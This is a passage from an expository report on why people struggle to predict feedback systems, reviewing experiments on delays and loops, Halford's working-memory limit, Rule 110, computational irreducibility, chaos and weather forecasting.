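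The real game has several managers whose orders affect one another, so the shopkeeper's arithmetic does not fully describe it. Sterman also found that most participants blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused. He suggests that this belief slows learning, because people who blame outside events have little reason to change how they order.

### Loop strength and delay

The product market always had the same capacity delay, and the beer game combines delays with many loops, so neither experiment separates the effect of delay from the effect of loop strength. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, varied delay and strength independently. Participants adjusted production over 30 rounds to keep an inventory close to its target while sales fluctuated randomly. In most trials, an extra 100 units of production also raised or lowered sales by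 30 or 60 units, at once or after two or four rounds. Diehl told participants the strength and delay of this effect before each trial.

He divided the lowest achievable cost by each participant's actual cost, so a perfect score is 1. These are the averages, adjusted for practice:

| Delay in rounds | −0.6 | −0.3 | No link | +0.3 | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.703 | 0.640 | 0.435 |
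| 2 | 0.450 | 0.666 | n/a | 0.566 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.438 | 0.546 | n/a | 0.662 | 0.493 |

The score, averaged over the delays, falls from 0.70 with no link to about 0.61 with a weak link and 0.48 with a strong one, and the direction of the link makes little difference. Delay seems to make no difference, as the scores averaged over the four strengths are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.53 for delays of zero, two and four rounds.

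Only nine people completed the experiment, which is too few to rule out an effect of delay. Diehl and Sterman later published *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995), a study of both factors in a similar task. In *Analysis of the effects of different complexity factors on the complexity* (2011), Özgün and Barlas group the 1995 study and Diehl's early study with other experiments on delay. They say many of these experiments found that delay harms performance, but Diehl's early study found no such effect.

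Özgün and Barlas's own experiments give almost the opposite result to Diehl's. In *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity* (2012), they had 24 engineering students bring a T-shirt inventory to a target and keep it there for 40 simulated days. Eight played versions in which production responded to their decisions only after a delay of 2 to 11 days. They cut production when the inventory was too high, saw nothing happen, cut it further, and then undershot the target. Their results were worse than in the plain version of the game, even after Özgün and Barlas subtracted the deviation that no player could have avoided. The length of the delay mattered more when the whole response arrived at once than when it was spread over many days.

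Another eight students played versions with two added loops. In the balancing loop, a large inventory raised sales, which drained the inventory. In the reinforcing loop, higher sales automatically raised production, which refilled it. Özgün and Barlas tested eight strengths of the reinforcing loop. Even at the strongest setting, scores were not significantly worse than in the plain game, and at three of the weaker settings they were significantly better. Practice may explain part of that gain, but Özgün and Barlas also credit the balancing loop, which helps steady the inventory.

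They attribute the reinforcing loop's harmlessness to players reaching the target within a few days, since the added loops have almost no effect near the target. With no delay, players could stop a deviation before the loop had amplified it. In the product market, new capacity took a year to catch up with a decision, and the word-of-mouth loop kept running in the meantime. This may be why stronger loops did so much damage there, but it does not explain Diehl's results, in which strong links lowered scores even without a delay.

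*Effects of systemic complexity factors on task difficulty* (2015), a later article on the same kind of inventory game, tested the factors separately and in combination. It too reports that only delay made players do worse than in the plain game.

The way a game keeps score can also create or hide an effect. In their 2011 experiment, Özgün and Barlas asked 20 students to set the price and advertising for a brand of lotion. Adding a delay lowered scores, but players with longer delays scored higher than players with shorter ones. A decision could bring in money immediately and do its damage later, so a longer delay gave players more time to profit before the damage appeared. When Özgün and Barlas scored each decision by the profit it would eventually have produced, the length of the delay no longer affected the scores. A stronger balancing loop also raised scores, apparently because it narrowed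 the difference between good and bad decisions and made the effects of each decision more regular.

### Displays, information and practice

Poor displays do not seem to fully explain why people fail at these tasks. *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (Atkins, Wood and Rutgers, 2002) compared participants who saw their results as graphs with others who saw them in tables. The reasons participants gave for their decisions showed that they knew about the complications in the task, but they could not deal with these effectively in either format. This fits the product market, where players had both a table and graphs of every variable.

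Information about how the system works seems to help more than another view of its results. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid, 1993), participants managed simulated software projects. Those given cognitive feedback (information about how the task's variables are related) performed best, followed by those given feedforward (advance guidance on how to approach the task). Better information reduced failure in these tasks, so at least some of that failure comes from a lack of adequate tools.

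Practice without such help can achieve little. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Participatory Simulations as Training Tools*, Diehl asked eight managers to run a growing technology company in a game they could play as often as they liked. According to the instructions, a player who only replaced worn-out equipment would finish with assets of $83 million. Most games ended below that figure, and three managers never reached it.

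They had a fairly short lesson to learn about when to borrow to expand. If customers waited about 13 weeks for delivery, the company earned more than its money would have earned in the bank, so borrowing to expand made sense, but at 39 weeks it earned less and expansion only enlarged the loss. One manager, who played 16 times, seemed to grasp that the waiting time mattered and held it at 13 weeks from about the twelfth game on. So at least one person learned to control a system with several loops, though it took many attempts. Diehl concluded that students should begin with exercises that teach one such lesson at a time.

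The version people practise on also matters. Özgün and Barlas had their inventory players repeat the plain game at the end. Students who had spent the session on versions with added loops did better than on their first attempt. Those who had spent it on delayed versions improved at the delayed game but not at the plain one.

### Whether the decline begins at two loops

These experiments fit a gradual decline better than a threshold at two loops. People make serious errors even in the bathtub task, which has no loop. Suppose the inflow drops steadily from 90 litres a minute to 60, while 50 litres a minute drain away. The level keeps rising, but more slowly, because water always enters faster than it leaves. Someone who draws the level falling along with the inflow has confused the amount in the bath with the rate at which it changes. Özgün and Barlas cite studies by Linda Booth Sweeney and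 John Sterman in 2000 and by Matthew Cronin and colleagues in 2009 as evidence that even educated people may fail to work out how a single accumulating quantity behaves.

The experiments with loops all contain accumulations too, such as customers, backlogs, inventories and factories. Some of the apparent failure to follow feedback may therefore be the same confusion that people show about a bath filling and draining. Love quotes Booth Sweeney and Sterman in support of his limit, but an error that occurs without any loops can't show that the limit is two loops.

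Performance also varied greatly while the number of loops stayed the same. All five product markets had the same loops, yet participants earned over two-thirds of the simple rule's profit in one and lost heavily in another. The markets differed in how strongly word of mouth drove sales and how far sales fell afterwards. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a review of 33 studies published between 1978 and 1997, found that measures of task complexity mostly had significant effects on performance. This is expected under either view, since a task can become more complex without gaining a loop.

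Diehl's experiment comes closer to a direct test, because participants create one loop by correcting the inventory and the link from production to sales adds a second. Scores fell by about 0.09 when he added a weak link, and by about another 0.13 when he doubled its strength. If people failed once there was a second loop, scores should have collapsed when he added the weak link. In Özgün and Barlas's inventory game, two extra loops did not measurably worsen performance.

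A defender of the threshold could fairly object that all these players were controlling a system and could correct themselves each round, while Love's limit concerns prediction in the head. Someone could keep an inventory on target by small corrections without being able to say where it would be in ten days. The same objection applies when Love's supporters cite poor results in management games. The bathtub task requires a prediction, but it has no feedback loop, so it cannot show what happens when there is a second loop.

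Even for prediction, the number of loops is an unreliable guide to difficulty. The shopkeeper who ignored her outstanding orders had one balancing loop, and her stock cycled endlessly between shortage and surplus. When she began to subtract those orders, she added a second balancing loop, because each order now reduced the next, yet her stock became much easier to predict. With k = 1, anyone who knew the rule could predict that the first delivery would end the shortage permanently.

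## The four-variable limit in working memory

The number of quantities a person has to consider together may be a better guide to how hard a system is to predict than the number of loops, which is a poor one. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues concluded that people reach their limit at about four variables when the effect of each depends on the others. Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, attributes this limit to working memory, where people hold and combine information.

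### Reading interactions from bar graphs

The experiment used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. For example, fertilizer and rainfall interact if fertilizer adds four tonnes of wheat per hectare in wet years but one tonne in dry years. To see this in a bar graph, a reader has to compare a four-tonne difference in height with a one-tonne difference. In a three-way interaction, the gap between those differences depends on a third variable, such as soil type. Each new variable adds another level of comparison. If every variable has two values, each new one also doubles the number of bars, so a two-way graph has four bars and a five-way graph has 32.

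Thirty academics had to complete partial descriptions of interactions to match bar graphs. They were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one comment about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." On five-way interactions, the participants did no better than chance.

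The academics' confidence fell along with their accuracy as the interactions became more complex, whereas Love reported misplaced confidence. They seem to have noticed when they could no longer follow the problem, perhaps because an unfinished comparison is easier to notice than an overlooked feedback loop.

Halford's team chose interactions because people cannot easily solve them in pieces. Comparing one pair of bars does not show whether rainfall changes the effect of fertilizer. The graphs showed the numbers, so the difficulty probably came from combining the comparisons, but the graph format may also have contributed. In *The effect of graphical format and instruction*, Ali and Peebles (2018) tested 76 undergraduates on graphs with three variables and found that, before any training, those with bar graphs did better than those with line graphs.

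The number four also depends on what counts as a variable. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) describes an earlier survey in which academics and graduate students who were used to interpreting interactions were asked for the most complex one they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way. The paper counts the outcome as well as its causes, so it takes the most common answer, three-way, to mean four variables. In 2005, however, Halford described a four-way interaction as having four dimensions, which leaves out the outcome, whereas the 1998 method would count five. The 1998 paper calls four a soft limit, and the two ways of counting are another reason not to treat it as exact.

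### Relations and remembered items

Halford, Wilson and Phillips measure the difficulty of a task by its relational complexity, the number of interacting variables a person must consider together in the task's most demanding step when using the easiest method available to people. Their example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money someone has, it relates two variables. If money matters more on important occasions, there are three. If hunger also makes people spend more, except when they are really poor, there are four.

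Relational complexity differs from the number of items a person remembers or the number of steps they take. Counting the peas in a box can take hundreds of steps, but each one is easy. A puzzle that Halford, Wilson and Phillips take from the psychologist John Sweller is short but hard. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The answer is Wednesday. Everyone knows the days of the week, but the solver can't use any of the clues without relating it to the others.

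Memory for separate items has a similar limit, which *The Magical Mystery Four* puts at three to five meaningful items in young adults. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, propose that storage and reasoning have related limits, one measured in items and the other in relationships between them, and a task can strain both. *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* points out that people also spend effort on unrelated information they must keep for later. According to *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*, people may also fail because they cannot reliably hold on to simpler relations, so they could make mistakes with far fewer than four variables.

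The limit also rises with age. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* gives the typical limit as two related variables at age two, three at age five and four in young adulthood. Brain maturation could explain this increase, which would support Love's view that biology limits prediction, but so could the schooling and practice children gain over the same years.

People who reach their limit may simplify the task without realizing it. Halford, Wilson and Phillips compare them to a researcher who tests three variables but analyses them only two at a time. Most of the researcher's conclusions will be right, but they will miss any effect that depends on all three variables. A similar simplification could explain why players in the beer game overlooked orders already on their way, although Sterman's ordering formula cannot show whether memory was the cause.

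An experiment with children suggests why controlling a system can be easier than predicting it. Glenda Andrews and Halford gave children rules such as "red above green" and "green above blue". The children found it easier to build a tower that followed the rules than to say in advance whether red or blue would be higher, because they could build by placing one block at a time but had to combine both rules to predict. When Andrews and Halford varied how many relations each decision required, that number explained most of the difference in difficulty. Whether the children were building or predicting made no significant further difference.

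### One step of a two-loop system

Halford's participants read graphs of fixed data, so applying his limit to feedback loops is an inference. To see what it would involve, put a rack of computers in the room with the delayed thermostat. The computers' fans work harder when the room is warm and give off more heat, which creates a reinforcing loop. Each minute, they add 20 per cent of the current excess temperature, while the thermostat removes half of the excess from a minute earlier:

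x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.2·x(t) − 0.5·x(t−1).

If the room is 10 degrees too warm for two minutes running, the next few steps are:

| Current excess | Excess a minute earlier | Fans add | Thermostat removes | Next excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 10 | 1.4 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 3.4 | 7 | 0.68 | 3.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.58 | 3.4 | 0.12 | 1.7 | −1.00 |

To work out the second row, a person needs five quantities: the current excess, the earlier excess, the two gains and the result. But the gains are the same at every step, and Halford, Wilson and Phillips say that a part of a relation with only one possible value does not add to its complexity, so this step relates three variables. The person can also do the arithmetic in stages, adding 20 per cent to 7 to get 8.4, halving 10 to get 5, then subtracting to get 3.4. Meanwhile they must remember the 7, because the thermostat will respond to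 it next.

A single update is therefore within Halford's limit. If the gains also changed, as the strength of word of mouth does when a market fills up, the step would relate five variables. Even then, a patient person could calculate each piece separately, as a computer does. Long delays add more numbers to remember. If the thermostat's reading were ten minutes old, the person would have to remember the current temperature and the ten before it. Even without the fans, those 11 numbers far exceed the three to five items that people can usually hold in working memory.

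People who make predictions in their heads often want to skip these steps and judge directly whether a system will settle. To do that, they have to consider the causes together. The formula for λ gives these results for the room:

| Fan gain | Thermostat gain | Thermostat delay | What happens to the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | One minute | It fades |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | One minute | It grows |
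| 0.2 | 0.5 | One minute | It swings, and the swings die out |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | One minute | It swings, and the swings grow |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | None | It fades quickly |

Making the thermostat stronger can stabilize or destabilize the room's temperature, depending on the fans' gain and the delay. The two gains, the delay and the outcome make four variables, which is about Halford's limit if the outcome counts as a variable. A delay in the fans would add a fifth. If the limit applies here, people should begin to fail around this point, but they should also fail with a single loop if its behaviour depends on enough variables. Two loops with fixed gains and no delays should be much easier.

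### Simulating movement in the imagination

People can also predict by picturing what will happen. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Intuitive Physics* describes a theory that people do this by building a mental model of a scene and moving it forward step by step, much as a video game does. Balaban and Ullman (2025), in *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, tested how many moving objects people can simulate this way. In nine experiments with 313 participants in total, they found the limit is probably one.

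Harvard University (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants watched one animated ball bounce, as if on a racquetball court, and others watched two balls bounce at completely different rhythms. After the balls vanished, participants had to continue the movement in their minds up to a set point. Participants who had watched one ball gave estimates that matched where it would have been, but responses changed substantially with two balls.

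Balaban and Ullman compared these responses with two computational models. The first simulated both balls at once, and the second simulated one ball at a time. If one ball needs two seconds to reach its end point and the other needs three, the first model takes three seconds and the second takes five. The one-at-a-time model fitted the responses better.

Further experiments ruled out several simpler explanations. The difficulty did not come from having to make two responses, and it remained when the balls disappeared behind something, as they might in real life, or moved much more simply. Strong cues that the two balls belonged together reduced the difficulty but did not remove it.

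People do much better with objects they can see. *Hemifield Effects in Multiple Identity Tracking* reports that observers can usually track three to five. *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* cites an experiment in which people tracked eight slow-moving objects with 94 per cent accuracy. So someone who can follow several quantities on a live display may be unable to imagine how those quantities will change next.

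The balls were easier to simulate than feedback loops in one respect, because neither affected the other, so a person could finish simulating one before starting the second. With two quantities that influence each other, the person would have to switch between them at every step and remember the latest value of each. This should be harder, but Balaban and Ullman tested movement in space, and people may not use the same kind of simulation for temperatures or sales.

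### When grouping and expertise help

People often get around the limit by grouping several variables into one, which psychologists call chunking. Velocity is distance divided by time, so it relates three variables, but a driver can read it as one number on a dial. Physics students can then use velocity to define acceleration, and acceleration to define force, without thinking about every underlying quantity at once. Halford, Wilson and Phillips consider chunking a major part of expertise.

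Chunking hides the relations inside the group. A speedometer does not show how speed would change if the same journey took half the time. *Planning Following Stroke* notes that this does not matter if the driver only needs to know the current speed. Chunking also requires experience in which the parts go together in the same way each time, so people cannot chunk a completely new system on first sight.

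Some feedback loops are easy to group. For example, a person can combine the shrinking town's births and deaths into a net loss of 2 per cent a year. The shopkeeper who counted goods on order as stock also reduced two quantities to one.

An engineer can use algebra to find less obvious groupings. Once the temperature in the computer room starts to swing, the fans affect how often it swings, but the size of the swings is still multiplied by √k each minute, where k is the thermostat's gain. An engineer who remembers this can immediately predict that the swings will grow at k = 1.1, while a novice would have to work through the steps. The engineer needs no aids to make this prediction, but probably needed them to learn the rule.

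These shortcuts work as long as the relations inside the group stay the same. If deaths rise as the town becomes crowded, the net change is no longer a fixed 2 per cent loss, and the person has to consider births and deaths separately again. Interacting loops are difficult to group because they often change each other's strength. A shift in loop dominance can make a familiar shortcut wrong without any visible change in the system's structure.

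Knowing a subject does not remove the limit. Halford said in a University of Queensland statement (1998) that overloaded operators typically have all the knowledge and skills they need, but have to combine too much information in one decision. Experts should therefore do better than novices on systems whose patterns they have learned, but they should lose much of that advantage when loops interact in an unfamiliar way. Testing this would require giving experts both kinds of system.

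### The cognitive window

A machine might find useful shortcuts that people cannot find themselves. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested whether rules learned by a program helped people play a simple game. They found that the rules could help or harm, and proposed that a helpful rule must fall within a "cognitive window", meaning that it is simple enough for people to learn and takes less mental work to apply than solving the problem from scratch.

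Participants played noughts and crosses and a disguised version called the Island Game, in which players claim nine territories and win by holding three on one island or three with the same resource. They chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine examples, and then chose moves in rotated or flipped versions of the original 15. Everyone saw the correct answers during training. One group also received explanations, in words and pictures, of rules that a program called MIPlain had learned.

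MIPlain's rule for winning in two moves was to make a move that leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. The player can check for pairs instead of imagining every possible reply, so the idea of a pair acts as a chunk. The rule for winning in three moves is longer because the player has to look past the opponent's reply to a position where the two-move rule applies.

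Ai and colleagues estimate how hard a rule is to learn from the number of rules a learner might have to consider. With m templates for building rules, p basic concepts, at most j conditions per clause and n clauses, that number is

mⁿ · p^((1+j)n).

With two templates, three concepts and two conditions, there are 54 possible rules with one clause and 2,916 with two. Each extra clause multiplies the number by 54, so a rule can quickly become too complex to learn. Ai and colleagues treat the exact limit as varying between groups of people.

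One way to measure the work of applying a rule is to add up the symbols a person would have to process along the way. One move on a noughts and crosses board comes to 34 by this measure. Halford's measure, relational complexity, considers only how many variables a person must relate in the hardest step. Counting a large box of peas would have a high total but low relational complexity. A rule for predicting feedback loops could fail by requiring too many steps or by requiring one step that relates too many variables.

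Compared with people who taught themselves, those who received rules inside the window did significantly better, and those who received rules outside it did significantly worse. A correct explanation can therefore leave someone less able to solve a problem than no explanation. By analogy, the √k rule would probably help someone predict the computer room, while a list of the nearly 200 important loops in Forrester's city model probably would not. However, the participants had to answer the final questions themselves, so their results do not show how well they would have done if they could have asked the program for each move.

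## Rule 110 and the weather as systems whose rules are known

A computer can do the steps that overload a person's working memory. But even someone who has a computer and knows every rule of a system may be unable to predict what it will do. The prediction may take too many steps to calculate, as with a simple imaginary machine called Rule 110, or nobody may be able to measure the system's starting state precisely enough, as with the weather.

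### Eight rules for a row of cells

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at once, step after step, according to a fixed rule. Each cell holds a 0 or a 1. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, states the rule briefly: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Every other cell keeps its value. This table lists all eight cases, with a similar automaton, Rule 90, for comparison:

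| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value under Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next value under Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The names come from reading each row of results as a binary number, so 01101110 is 110. Starting from a single 1 in an endless row of 0s, Rule 110 produces:

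| Step | Row |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 3 | 1101 |
| 4 | 11111 |
| 5 | 110001 |

At step 1, the 0 to the left of the original 1 becomes 1 because the cell on its right is 1. At step 3, the middle cell of 111 becomes 0 because it has a 1 on each side. At step 5, the three middle cells of 11111 become 0 for the same reason. It is easy to predict that the pattern will gain one cell on the left at every step and that its two end cells will always be 1, but the cells in between are much harder to predict.

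Both automata are full of feedback loops, because each cell affects its neighbours and they affect it in return. Yet Rule 90 is easy to predict. Under that rule, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, so a single 1 grows into 101, then 10001, then 1010101. Wolfram, in *Pascal's triangle and rule 90*, gives a formula for any later cell. At step t, the cell n places from the start has the value

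C(t, (t + n)/2) mod 2 if t + n is even, and 0 if it is odd.

C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from t, and "mod 2" means the cell is 1 when this number is odd. At step 3 the numbers are 1, 3, 3 and 1, all odd, which gives the four 1s in 1010101. The number of 1s in row t is 2 raised to the number of 1s in the binary form of t. Since 1,000 in binary is 1111101000, which has six 1s, the number of 1s in row 1,000 is 2⁶ = 64. Finding this by running the rule would take about a million cell updates.

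The formula exists because Rule 90 only adds. If p, q and r are the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour, and only the remainder after division by 2 counts, the two rules are

Rule 90: p + r

Rule 110: q + r + qr + pqr.

Under Rule 90, a person can follow each starting 1 separately and add up the results. The products in Rule 110 make the effect of one cell depend on the others, as in the interactions that Halford's participants had to read from bar graphs. Following two adjacent 1s separately under Rule 110 and adding the results gives 101, but the rule produces 111. This example shows only that one shortcut fails, so evidence that no general shortcut exists had to come from elsewhere.

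### A computer made of moving patterns

A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of instructions. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program. In 1985, the physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that Rule 110 could also carry out any computation. Cook proved this in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. He worked out the proof while he was Wolfram's research assistant.

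The proof uses patterns called gliders, which travel across a repeating background and change when they collide. Building a Turing machine directly out of gliders would be difficult, so Cook went through simpler machines. He translated the Turing machine into a tag system, the tag system into a cyclic tag system, and the cyclic tag system into a starting row for Rule 110.

A tag system reads the first symbol of a string, adds other symbols to the end according to that symbol, and deletes a fixed number from the front. One of Cook's examples, by the researcher Liesbeth De Mol, has three rules: A adds CY, C adds A, and Y adds AAA. Deleting two symbols each time, AAA becomes

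AAA → ACY → YCY → YAAA → AAAAA.

This tag system halves even numbers and replaces an odd number x with (3x + 1)/2, so 3 leads to 5, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have not proved that every starting number eventually reaches 1, although the rules take only a minute to learn. Cook notes that Rule 110 can run this system too.

A cyclic tag system is simpler still. Its string contains only Ys and Ns, and it cycles through a fixed list of other strings. At each step it deletes the first symbol and, if that symbol was a Y, adds the current string from the list. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) divides Cook's proof into two results: some cyclic tag system can simulate a universal Turing machine, and Rule 110 can simulate that cyclic tag system. In the starting row, a central stretch of cells encodes the string. A repeating pattern on the right supplies the list, and another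 on the left supplies necessary gliders at regular intervals.

Cook arranged the translation so that the sequence 01101001101000 appears if and only if the original Turing machine halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every machine, whether it will halt. So no program can decide, for every starting row, whether that sequence will ever appear.

*On the Dynamic Qualitative Behaviour of Universal Computation* (2012) concludes that universality makes a system's dynamics unpredictable. This is too broad, because Turing's result concerns an unlimited future. Anyone can find row 1,000,000 of Rule 110 by running it for a million steps. Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal requires a starting row with patterns that repeat forever on both sides, so it does not show that the rows grown from a single 1 are hard to predict.

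### How much time a shortcut could save

Cook's original simulation was exponentially slow because it wrote numbers as tallies, with 1,000 marks for the number 1,000, where binary needs ten digits. Neary and Woods avoided this in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006) and showed that Rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine in polynomial time, meaning that the simulation time grows no faster than a fixed power of the machine's own running time. Predicting t steps of Rule 110 is therefore P-complete.

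P is the class of problems that one computer can solve in polynomial time. NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors, working in parallel, can solve in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, and its square is about 400, so such a method might need hundreds of rounds of work instead of a million steps. P-complete problems are the hardest in P to speed up this way. If one of them were in NC, every problem in P would be too.

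Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, conclude that nobody can hope for such a speed-up on Rule 110 unless P = NC. Most researchers believe P and NC are different, but nobody has proved it. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) reports that prediction is also P-complete for small Turing machines that simulate Rule 110, even when they start from a bounded pattern, so the result does not depend on endless patterns.

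P-completeness doesn't rule out smaller savings. In ten steps, a cell can be affected only by itself and the ten cells on each side. Those 21 cells have 2²¹, or about two million, possible arrangements. A computer could work out the result for each arrangement once, store the results in a table, and then advance ten steps at a time.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that predicting a cell of Rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence. But it also notes that a problem that is hard to parallelize in general may have many easy cases, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

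Liu and colleagues are mainly interested in what AI systems can predict. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass takes the same number of sequential steps however far ahead it has to predict. They conclude that a single pass cannot solve Rule 110 in general, which again relies on unproved but widely held assumptions about parallel computing. A model that writes out intermediate results gets more sequential steps and can solve more problems. An AI assistant could therefore predict Rule 110 for a person by writing out the steps, but it should not be expected to do so in a single pass.

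### Computational irreducibility

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting it takes almost as many computational steps as the process itself. He distinguishes this from chaos, in which prediction fails because nobody knows the starting conditions exactly. An irreducible process can take that much work to predict even when the predictor has all the information.

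Wolfram's claim is stronger than what Cook, Neary and Woods proved. Their results rule out certain kinds of prediction, one of them conditionally, but do not establish that predicting Rule 110 requires computing almost every step. Wolfram accepts that people can find limited shortcuts in Rule 110, for example when there are only a few gliders, spaced far apart. He calls the idea that a great many systems are irreducible an assertion. He supports it by pointing out how few regularities people find in complex patterns, but people might miss regularities that exist.

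Predicting a system in less detail may take much less computation. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into "supercells" and looked at them only at intervals. They searched for simple rules that describe how the supercells change, and found that even irreducible automata can be predictable at this level. *Prediction* (2010) reports that the method worked for Rule 110.

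*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues from such results that irreducibility only reflects a failure to find the right variables. In its example, the molecules of air in a room move chaotically, but the air's pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. That law can be used to predict pressure, but not where a particular molecule will be. Similarly, a description of Rule 110 that blurs neighbouring cells together could lose the 14 cells that show whether a computation has halted.

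Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, applies Wolfram's idea to neural networks in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*. Because developers grow networks through training and do not design their workings, Ball counts them among "emergent orders", like markets or living things, which organize themselves without a central plan. He equates emergent order with computational irreducibility and concludes that parts of any network will remain illegible to people. He also cites a later essay in which Wolfram argues that forcing machine learning to produce understandable systems would prevent it from using irreducible processes and probably make it much less successful.

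Ball's inference from emergence to irreducibility is weak, because the pattern in Rule 90 also arises from local interactions without a plan, and it has a formula. Even if a network were irreducible, people could still predict its individual outputs in practice by running a copy, which gives the output of a forward pass exactly. Irreducibility would only mean that no method could do the same with much less computation. Ball expects engineers to make networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", though perhaps never perfectly so. He mainly claims that people will not be able to explain them.

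A better argument for a limit on explanation does not depend on how the network came about. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) describes a theorem from another paper that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong for some inputs. The theorem does not establish how many inputs, or whether they matter. An explanation that fails on one strange input in a billion might still be enough for an overseer. *Why the Valuable Capabilities* goes further and claims that a model's valuable abilities are the unexplainable ones, but it also says that partial explanations can narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

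According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), code and mathematics completely specify neural networks, so the networks are hard to predict mostly because they are hard to understand. Theorists have made some progress by studying imaginary networks of infinite width, whose training follows much simpler equations. This is similar to how physicists describe a gas by its pressure instead of tracking each molecule. The paper also notes that theorists often cannot use existing theory to predict when a network will work on new data.

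### Small errors that double

Chaos can defeat prediction even when a formula exists. A standard example is the logistic map,

x(t+1) = r·x(t)·(1 − x(t)),

where x is a population as a fraction of the largest possible one. It has the same two loops, growth and crowding, as the population model at the beginning of the report. At r = 2, populations that start at 0.51 and 0.52 are both within 0.00001 of 0.5 after two steps, so an error in measuring the start hardly matters. At r = 4, the same starts give:

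| Step | From 0.51 | From 0.52 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.520 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.099 | 0.357 | 0.258 |
| 6 | 0.357 | 0.918 | 0.561 |
| 7 | 0.918 | 0.301 | 0.617 |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.842 | 0.540 |
| 9 | 0.843 | 0.533 | 0.310 |
| 10 | 0.530 | 0.996 | 0.465 |

This is sensitivity to initial conditions. Someone who measured the starting population as 0.52 when it was really 0.51 would forecast a population near its maximum at step 6, when the true figure would be about a third of the maximum.

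The reason becomes clear if x is written as sin²θ. Then 4x(1 − x) = 4·sin²θ·cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step simply doubles the angle, and

x(t) = sin²(2ᵗ·θ₀).

This formula gives any later value directly from the starting angle θ₀, but it multiplies an error in that angle by 2ᵗ. If the error starts at e and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches E, the forecast lasts for

t = log₂(E/e) steps.

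Halving e extends the forecast by exactly one step, however small e already is. Making the measurement about a thousand times more precise extends it by ten. In other systems errors may take longer to double, but as long as the doubling time stays constant, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by one doubling time.

The doubling is an average. In the table, the difference between the populations first shrinks to about an eighth of its size, then nearly quadruples three times in a row. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, make a related objection to the Lyapunov exponent, the usual measure of chaos. The exponent gives the average growth rate of infinitely small errors over infinite time, but real errors may grow much faster over a limited time. They define sensitivity more loosely, to mean that small initial changes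 may eventually lead to very different behaviour, and argue that neural network training is also sensitive in this sense.

Someone who cannot predict a chaotic population at step 100 can still predict some of its long-run behaviour. At r = 4, the population always stays between 0 and 1, and from almost any starting value it spends about 20 per cent of its time below 0.1.

### How far ahead weather forecasts reach

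Weather forecasters have to do a large calculation without knowing the exact starting state of the atmosphere. In numerical forecasting, a computer divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the air in each part will change. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) found that the useful range of forecasts had grown by about one day per decade. Better observations, better models and faster computers all contributed, which means that much of the earlier failure was due to inadequate tools.

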